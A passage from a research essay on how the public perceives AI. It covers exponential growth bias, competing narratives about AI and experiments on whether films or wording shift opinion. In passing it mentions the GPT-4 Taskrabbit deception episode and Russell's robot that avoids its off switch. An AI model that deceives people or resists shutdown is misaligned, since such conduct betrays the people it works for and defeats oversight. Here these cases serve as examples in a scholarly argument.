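where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restate the formula. Taking α as 1 and β as 0.2, a person looking at a quantity that doubles every period expects it to grow by about 15 per cent. After five more periods it is 32 times as large, and the person expected it to be twice as large. For the pollution series the formula gives about 400. Simply adding the last year's increase of 93 five more times gives 613, so these participants fell short even of a straight line drawn through the last two points.

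As the title of the 1978 paper indicates, a longer series did not improve people's guesses. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series, giving people figures that shrank from 1971 to 1975, and asked for either the 1980 value or the year in which the series would reach a certain level. People misjudged the shrinking series much less than growing ones.

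The error also shows up in household finance. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), used American survey data in which people imagined buying $1,000 worth of furniture and paying for it in twelve monthly instalments. They stated the total they would expect to repay and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who repays $1,200 might say 20 per cent, but the true annual rate is about 35 per cent because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Almost everyone guessed too low, and the households with the larger errors borrowed more and saved less. Stango and Zinman called the underlying tendency exponential growth bias and defined it, as quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, as the tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". That review protocol adds that the bias appears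 even among people with advanced training in mathematics. People don't seem to notice it, either. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer paid participants for accuracy and found that they still strongly overestimated how good their answers were.

The bias can change what people want governments to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in mid-March 2020. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, participants saw the number of infections and the doubling time, then predicted the next fifteen days. They treated the growth as largely linear. Those whom the researchers led through the arithmetic step by step made smaller errors and were more willing to support social distancing.

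### From the laboratory to AI

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recalled that politicians and journalists kept treating the Covid pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made its scale obvious. He thought people were repeating the mistake with AI. They saw a model make errors and concluded that it would never do the job, or they noticed little difference between two successive models and announced that progress had stopped. He extended the measured trend in time horizons and predicted that models would work on their own for eight hours by the middle of 2026. The time horizons on the chart that Marcus criticises have since passed eight hours.

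*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the problem "exponential blindness" and compares the public to people on a beach who carry on as normal after the sea has drawn back. According to the essay, AI's time horizon doubles every five to seven months. If it doubles every six months, it becomes 16 times as long in two years. A person who made the error from the 1975 experiment, with β at 0.2, would expect it to become only about 1.7 times as long.

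The laboratory finding fits some of these cases better than others, because participants in the experiments could see the numbers. Most of the public has never seen a chart of time horizons and judges AI by using a chatbot or reading the news. Schrittwieser's complaint about successive models describes a different mistake, failing to see the growth at all. With a six-month doubling time, a model released two months after the last one handles tasks only about 26 per cent longer, and few people would notice that in conversation.

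AI researchers commonly use doubling times and logarithmic scales, so people who follow their charts see the data in a form that reduces the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found that this bias was much smaller when growth was described by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found, in a study of 521 people, that a logarithmic scale helped, as did knowing some mathematics.

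The think tank's main example is therefore a poor one. In it, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to level off. On the day their preprint came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend, which the essay treats as a refutation. The new models do count against a plateau in early 2026. But the researchers had fitted a curve and defended it, so even if they chose the wrong one, their mistake was not a failure of intuition.

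### If the growth is not exponential

All of this assumes that AI progress really is exponential over the period in question. If it isn't, a cautious guess may be correct.

That may have happened during the pandemic. German experts and politicians repeatedly warned of exponential growth in infections. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* compared a straight line and an exponential as models of how many people fell ill each day before Germany's lockdown. The straight line accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation and the exponential for about 42 per cent. People may already have been avoiding one another, which would have slowed the virus. But a forecaster who extends an exponential assumes that nothing like that will happen. In *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, the business scholar Amar Bhidé gives an example much like Brooks's iPods. One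 could also have fitted an exponential to the early growth of website audiences in the 1999 internet bubble.

Psychologists could test whether exponential growth bias explains what the public expects of AI. They would ask a large sample of people how long a task AI will be able to complete in a year, after showing one group no data, another the past figures as a plain list, and a third the same figures as a doubling time. A year later, they would compare the guesses with the result. If the trend held, and the first two groups had guessed far too low while the third came close, the bias would be a good explanation. If the third group also guessed low, its members probably had some other reason for doubt, such as expecting a ceiling. If progress slowed enough for the low guesses to come true, the public would have been right about AI, whatever its reasons. Psychology can't predict whether AI's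 growth will stay exponential, because that depends on chips, money, data and research.

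## The case that stories about AI steer attention and power

The two camps described so far disagree about whether the public expects too much of AI or too little. Other critics, many of them social scientists, think accuracy isn't the only issue, because people also use stories about AI to decide which problems matter and whom to trust with them. Suppose a parliament has time for one hearing on AI. Members who picture a future superintelligence will probably invite the heads of AI companies, while members who picture software that rejects rental applicants will invite housing lawyers. Even if both pictures are accurate, the choice between them would determine which problem gets the hearing and who speaks as an expert.

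### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, calls a shared picture of this kind a sociotechnical imaginary. The term dates from 2009, when it referred to national projects in science and the idea of the nation that went with them, according to *Shaping the future* by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne. In 2015 Jasanoff broadened it to mean a vision of a desirable future, including the social order that advances in science and technology would make possible. A group must hold the vision collectively, institutions must have made it stable, and people must perform it in public.

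A popular film does not meet this definition by itself. Skynet, for example, is known to audiences worldwide, but no ministry plans for it. The promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" comes much closer, because governments backed nuclear power with money and laws. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, imagined futures help policymakers justify new investment in this way.

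In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) apply the idea to futures people fear as well as futures they want. They compare three manifestos, each from a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could cause human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised people.

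| | Predicted future | Remedy | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A superintelligence with the wrong goals disempowers or kills humanity | A global "off switch" for AI development | Governments together, guided by experts |
| Andreessen | Abundance, unless regulators cause stagnation | Free markets and more technology | Entrepreneurs |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | Shared design, and the right to refuse a system | The communities affected |

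Each manifesto gives the leading role to people its authors already trust, as the last column of the table shows, so a reader who accepts the prediction may also accept the choice of leaders without noticing. This observation is more useful than Oldenburg and Papyshev's conclusion that all three manifestos are deterministic because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. A warning of that kind is not fatalistic and may be correct, as when an engineer says that a bridge will fall unless someone repairs it.

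The takeover story can also serve opponents of AI regulation. Andreessen's manifesto associates people who urge caution with Frankenstein and the Terminator. The association helps his argument if readers find those stories silly and put the case for regulation in the same category.

One text cannot represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. They find similar assumptions in government documents, but a law can resemble a manifesto because both were written in response to the same facts. They propose that governments mostly respond to harms they can observe, and treat catastrophes as hypotheses to test. They point to nuclear regulators, who learned from accidents, but admit that the comparison may fail if the first AI catastrophe leaves nobody able to learn from it. Their proposal therefore also favours some problems over others,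 because it gives priority to harms that people survive and can study.

### Sentences with nobody in them

Most stories about AI that officials encounter are claims in speeches, press releases and newspapers rather than fiction. Examples include the claims that AI will take our jobs or make neutral decisions. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, goes through a dozen of these claims and repeatedly asks whom they leave out. "AI takes jobs" leaves out the managers who decide that cutting jobs is profitable. Saying that AI "decides" who gets a loan leaves out the bank that bought the system and chose what it should optimise. When companies promise to "democratise" AI, they usually mean that more businesses can rent it, while the owners keep control. Rehak thinks some of these claims persist because people misunderstand the technology and others because they serve a commercial purpose.

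He also argues against the idea that AI will solve climate change by supplying better information. Governments already know about deforestation and rising carbon dioxide, he says, but lack the will or the power to act. A planning system cannot find the "optimal" city until somebody has decided how much a parking space matters compared with a cyclist's safety. That decision is political, and presenting the system's result as neutral hides it.

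Rehak classes every existing system, including large language models, as narrow AI built for one kind of task, a label that no longer fits chatbots and coding agents. He also concludes too quickly that, because AI has no intentions of its own, nobody should expect a catastrophe from an uncontrollable one. Russell's argument about badly specified objectives doesn't depend on AI having intentions in Rehak's sense. Rehak's point about responsibility still holds, because however capable a system becomes, some organisation trained it and another switched it on.

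### Who gains from godlike machines

Companies have a financial motive for talking about enormously powerful AI. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes developers of very large models who constantly announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is months or weeks away and make this central to their pitch to investors. AGI roughly means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, says this talk lends AI a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. A government that believes this has little reason to consider whether AGI should be built at all.

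Frightening stories may sell products too. Harari's tale of GPT-4 and the Taskrabbit worker closely follows the version OpenAI published in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine points out that OpenAI's version left out the researchers' prompts and interventions. Gefter guesses that companies volunteer such accounts because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". The linguist Emily Bender says companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", as reported in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

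*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, extends the argument from companies to countries. It says that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations race to build it first, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also says that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

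The argument from interest conflates two claims that affect a company differently. Saying that its machine will be immensely powerful helps a company raise money, while saying that it may be unable to control the machine gives regulators a reason to stop the work. A large company might still welcome strict rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, but Andreessen, who makes his living by investing in technology, treats talk of extinction as a threat to progress. MIRI's call for governments to halt development doesn't look like a sales pitch, and neither does Christiano's call for companies to stop training bigger models.

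A motive is also weak evidence about whether a claim is true. If a company would have run an advertisement whether or not its claim was true, the advertisement, like a film, is very little evidence for the claim. A listener needs evidence that the company did not choose, such as the full record of prompts in the Taskrabbit case. Academics who study present harms also compete for grants and attention, and that is no reason to dismiss their findings.

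### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Many of the same critics make what researchers call the distraction argument. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by asking people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender list such problems, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

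The argument assumes that attention is limited, so time spent discussing extinction is time not spent on bias, misinformation and job loss. Most people who make it think extinction is unlikely, but someone could believe that the danger is real and still worry that it will monopolise the discussion. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* came close to this view, saying that the vivid stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

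*Nature and the machines* calls the *Nature* editorial "a serious failure of judgement", arguing that an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong. A small probability of human extinction could deserve attention even from people who expect the sceptics to be right. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, deny that concern about extinction has to compete with concern about AI's current problems, and argue that work on those problems could help to prevent extinction.

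Both sides may also overlook some harms, and the usual list of present harms is itself selective. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the extinction debate nor that list describes what AI may do to the global South, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that took place before large language models existed.

### The test by Hoes and Gilardi

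For two years, people on both sides mostly asserted their answer. Then *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments on the question, with 10,800 participants in all. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

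One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The adjusted *P* value shows how likely a result that large would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

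| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
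| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, though only one of those increases was statistically reliable. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

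The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. The third experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its estimate deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and its participants rated every statement in a category, whereas earlier participants rated one chosen at random. Its unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with only a very small fall. The second experiment included Britons and the third did not, so a larger effect in Britain remains possible.

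Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

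That is a fair summary of how people respond shortly after reading five headlines, but Hanna, Bender and Nature were mainly worried about how institutions divide limited attention and money. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, while an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it. A foundation can spend a grant only once, and a legislative committee that hears from Hinton in the morning has only the afternoon for other witnesses. The experiments didn't test these tradeoffs. Their control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that dropped an extinction story would have printed a different one. A single reading also couldn't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, much of which participants had probably already seen by 2024.

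To test the institutional claim, researchers would have to count front pages, grants and hours of hearings before and after a burst of extinction coverage, like the one in spring 2023. Even then, they would have trouble separating the effect of that coverage from the effect of ChatGPT, which had made all kinds of AI more newsworthy a few months earlier. The distraction argument has failed as a claim about public concern, but whether it holds for institutions remains open until someone does this well.

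### Which warnings make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 campaign messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

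Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of survey shows priorities more clearly than the Zurich ratings because it makes people choose. The scores show how much stronger one message is than another, but not how many people any message would move, which might be many even for the lowest message or very few even for the highest. Nobody in the survey had to sign anything. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and a single line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the whole mental health score. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

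Trippenbach and colleagues are open about wanting to mobilise the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do worse than the others. But they did have a strategy to confirm, since Seismic's earlier polling had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and they present the test as validation.

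Their plan reverses the distraction argument. They hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks. They concede that a campaign might stall at age limits for chatbots. They also think films have made their work harder, because killer robots and charismatic heroes make an AI takeover seem like a superhero villain's plot rather than a serious political issue. This is plausible, but the survey tested messages, not films.

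### Fiction as rehearsal

The same paper credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with helping to mobilise the public. So even campaigners who complain about Hollywood think a story can prepare people for something they have never seen. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* collects the arguments for trying this with AI. Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, calls fiction a "public space for experimentation and reflection" because authors don't have to follow what engineers are building. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says that people can't reduce risks they can't imagine.

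The institute has acted on this by running a competition in which teams invent futures with friendly AI, and by helping to run a television script contest. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until the first murder in a generation unsettles them. Such a drama could help viewers think through questions that benchmarks don't cover, such as whether the police should see everything the town's AI knows. But a campaign group that rewards hopeful scripts is also choosing which futures people imagine, and hopeful scripts are no more reliable as forecasts than frightening ones.

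A very short story can make a distinction clear if its author keeps to one question. In Quanta Magazine's essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo imagines a robot that has to keep its own body going. Its skills fade when it doesn't practise, and it overheats when it does. If asked to go to Mars, it might answer that the trip is too risky and that the human should go. The scene proves nothing about real systems, but it separates two worries. One is that a machine that cared about its own survival above all else might be a poor servant. The other is raised by Russell's robot, which avoids the off switch only to fetch the coffee.

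David Kirby, who studies how scientists and film-makers work together, describes a more direct effect in *The Future Is Now* (2010). He argues that film-makers can create public interest in an invention, and help inventors find money, by showing it as necessary, workable and safe before anyone has built it. The characters use it casually, as part of everyday life. Kirby calls such an invention a "diegetic prototype", meaning one that works within the world of the story. For *Minority Report* (2002), the engineer John Underkoffler designed a computer that Tom Cruise's character controls by moving his hands in the air. Underkoffler later co-founded a company that built real versions.

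Kirby's cases show that a film can help get an invention developed, but they can't show how often, because scholars tend to study the screen inventions that led to real ones. His account implies that a company has reason to like cheerful films about AI because they show the technology working, which is also why Gefter thinks it likes frightening system cards.

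## Whether films and series change what people believe about AI

Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that films change what audiences believe about AI. The Royal Society worried in its report that films cause needless alarm, while the Seismic Foundation's campaigners complain that they make a real danger look silly. Psychologists and communication researchers have been testing the assumption for about fifteen years. They have good evidence that people draw on images from films when they talk about AI. Their evidence that films change opinions of AI is weak and conflicting, and they have rarely tested whether films change beliefs about what AI can do.

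### How a film could change a belief

According to cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed for television, long exposure slowly shifts viewers' picture of the world towards what television shows most often. If most machines on television turn on their makers, heavy viewers should be more likely than light viewers to expect this of real machines, and one extra film should make little difference. Some researchers apply the theory to single genres, because people can watch a lot of television without seeing any robots.

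People experience transportation when a story absorbs them so much that they lose their distance from it. If transportation changes beliefs, a single film can change a viewer's mind, and the most absorbed viewers should be affected most. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read a story and then used claims from it, including false ones, to answer general knowledge questions. They relied on the story less when it had a fantastic setting, so people may partly separate science fiction from what they believe about the real world.

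Films and series can also affect survey answers through ease of recall, even if viewers learn nothing from them. People often base their answers on whatever comes to mind first, which depends partly on what they have seen recently or often. Reminding people of *The Terminator* just before asking them about AI should therefore change their answers, but the effect should fade as the film becomes less fresh in their minds.

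J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave combine parts of these ideas in a theory that the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018) quotes at length. They argue that people build "synthetic experiences" out of stories, and that these mix with factual knowledge and displace some of it. They reject the view that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts.

### What frequent viewers think of AI

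*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) reports an early survey of 287 people, 132 recruited at a London cinema event and 155 online. Respondents said which of twelve robot films they had seen and answered an eleven-item questionnaire on their attitudes to robots. Those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so film watching accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Seeing *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, went with slightly warmer attitudes, while seeing *The Terminator* or *2001* made no detectable difference.

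A larger American survey found the opposite, according to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research published in English up to 2025. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee questioned a random sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015, and those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The association was moderate and remained after Liang and Lee adjusted for demographic differences.

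In a study published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. They also gave respondents a list of films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so they had science fiction fresh in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Some respondents read the phrase "killer robots" where others read "autonomous weapons". Young and Carpenter describe the study on the website Good Authority.

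Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Ease of recall may therefore matter mainly for people who have seen a lot of science fiction. That result comes from a small group of keen fans, though, so it is more likely to be chance than a result from the full sample would be. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*.

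Supporters of autonomous weapons accuse campaigners of using film images to scare the public. Carpenter's surveys provide little support for that accusation. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, she reported that 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans opposed such weapons. She also found that support for a ban was the same whether or not the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". When respondents in the 2018 study explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

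Nader, Toprac and colleagues used focus groups and a national online survey with 1,222 responses to study whether entertainment is a major influence on how Americans see AI (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). They called the public's knowledge of AI "patchy" and found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were significantly related to their beliefs about real AI. The influence could run in either direction. Someone who already thinks that real machines could never have feelings will probably judge a film about a lovesick computer unrealistic, so the two beliefs will match even if that person learned nothing from the film.

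### A survey that asked the same people twice

The most informative survey is by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), reported in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI by averaging each person's answers to three questions, about developing, funding and banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Because they had each person's earlier score, they could test whether science fiction viewing predicted a change in support.

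Viewing had no significant overall relationship with support in March or with the change in support by autumn. Total hours of television, which should matter according to the original form of cultivation theory, had no significant overall relationship with either. However, people who followed technology news almost every day became more favourable, by about 0.3 points compared with people who seldom followed it.

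Brewer and colleagues then looked at combinations of habits and found effects in both directions. Among people who followed technology news closely, science fiction fans scored 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. Among fans, those who often talked about technology scored 1.77 and those who hardly ever did scored 2.65. They suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive, made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible, while fans talking to each other focused on the menacing ones.

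These gaps describe unusual people. The published coefficients reproduce the gaps only when the remaining habit is set to its lowest level, so the fans who score 2.89 read technology news almost daily but hardly ever talk about technology. Under the same coefficients, someone who watches, reads and talks as much as the scales allow is predicted to score only about 0.1 points higher than someone who does almost none of these things. Adding combinations of habits to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating them.

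The researchers also asked everyone for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11 per cent named something from science fiction. Only 35 of the 1,936 people mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world, while 554 said something about robots. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a fictional machine, with the odds rising by about a third for each step up the viewing scale. But people who named one were no less supportive of AI than anyone else.

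Dangers of all kinds, including job losses and surveillance, came up in 13 per cent of answers, and benefits in 9 per cent. News stories from the same months presented AI as progress more often (55 per cent) than as a danger (33 per cent). Films don't seem to explain the difference, because frequent viewers didn't mention dangers more often than other people.

### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | People | Outcome | People who watched more had |
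|---|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | 287, mostly British and American, 2010 | Negative attitudes to robots | Warmer attitudes |
| Liang and Lee | 1,541 Americans, 2015 | Fear of autonomous robots and AI | More fear |
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 Americans, 2013 | Opposition to autonomous weapons | More opposition |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,205 Americans, twice in 2020 | Support for AI | No overall difference |

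Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. A fan of *Wall-E* can want a robot that does housework and still object to one that decides whom to shoot. The researchers also classify films differently. Riek and colleagues put Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* among the films with negative portrayals, while Brewer and colleagues list its robots among the helpful and heroic ones.

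The bigger difficulty is self-selection, because people choose what they watch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a population loves technology and rates its support for AI at 3 out of 4, while the other half rates its support at 2. If 80 per cent of the technology lovers watch science fiction and 20 per cent of the others do, viewers will average 2.8 and non-viewers 2.2, even if no film has changed anyone's mind. If the films had lowered each viewer's support by 0.3, viewers would still average 2.5, above the non-viewers' 2.2, and a survey would wrongly suggest that science fiction makes people like AI.

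Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that science fiction fans are probably already interested in technology. Conversely, people who are uneasy about machines may enjoy films that reflect their unease. Surveying the same people twice helps because it accounts for where each person started. But it can't rule out that something else, such as a new job at a technology company, changed both what a person watched and what they believed. To rule that out, researchers have to randomly assign what people watch.

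### Experiments with a film and with pictures

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, with an average age of 21, to watch one of two complete films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about a supposed time traveller and has no robots. The students answered questions straight afterwards and again about 16 days later.

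Students who had seen the robot film felt they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot is. Their ratings were 1.0 point higher on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later. Because there were so few students, the 0.16-point difference is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of nearly 0.7.

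Appel and colleagues instead emphasise an indirect path. Students with a clearer idea of the robot felt that it fitted their values better, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the choice of film was random, so a student who already liked robots could easily have scored high on all three measures. The result for clarity is much more trustworthy, though it concerns how clear the students felt their idea was, not whether it was correct. *The Terminator* might also leave a viewer with a very clear but mistaken idea of AI.

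The two films absorbed their audiences about equally, with absorption scores of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7. The transportation account predicts that the most absorbed students in each group would change more than the others, but they did not. A sample of 56 is too small for this result to count heavily against the account.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used a far larger sample but showed participants much less fiction. The participants were the same 1,936 Americans whom Brewer and colleagues interviewed in March 2020, so the two papers are not independent checks on each other. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence about its promise, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. Each participant also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking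 robots, or Skynet's logo with a Terminator and the Marvel villain Ultron.

Support averaged 2.59 on the 0–4 scale after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed reliably from the 2.50 average among people who read no extra sentence. The pictures, including the one of the Terminator, had no significant effect by themselves.

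Words and pictures did have a small joint effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. That gap exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.3 points. Pintér cites this experiment as a sign that films may fundamentally influence whether the public accepts AI, but that reading is far too strong. A picture of a Terminator is a much weaker stimulus than a two-hour film, and the pictures had an effect only when paired with a sentence that interpreted them.

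In a thesis on the same subject, Obozintsev also found that hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI had almost no effect on participants' opinions of it. But their comments suggested that killer robots from entertainment were part of how they understood the technology.

Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched films and read an article about humans and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér rightly objects that the answers are little evidence of the films' effect, because the researchers hadn't asked the students what they thought beforehand.

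### Whether human-sounding words mislead

Critics such as Mitchell and Rehak also blame everyday language that describes a program as "thinking" or "deciding". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording affects readers. Between January and May 2026, the researchers had Americans read seven or eight pages about either large language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Each text had two versions, with recommendation systems described as "smart engines" in one and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants.

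Participants answered questions on thirteen measures before and after reading, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, so it can support either the presence or the absence of an effect.

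With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match teachers. There was weak evidence of an effect on that question among people who had read about language models, but one stray result among thirteen measures is not surprising.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. A single sitting can therefore change some opinions. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after, which may explain part of the drop. The results were inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the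 measure closest to the takeover story.

This fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, in which headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe. Readers respond more to what a text claims than to whether its verbs sound human. The result doesn't fully rule out an effect of everyday language. Even the plainer texts used the terms "deep learning" and "AI", and readers in 2026 had already heard about thinking machines for years. Reading a few pages without such language may not be enough to undo that exposure.

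### Stories people use without believing them

The experiments found weak effects on opinion, yet people constantly mention films when they discuss AI. Interviews help explain how both can be true. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in non-technical subjects in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and a different 30 in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

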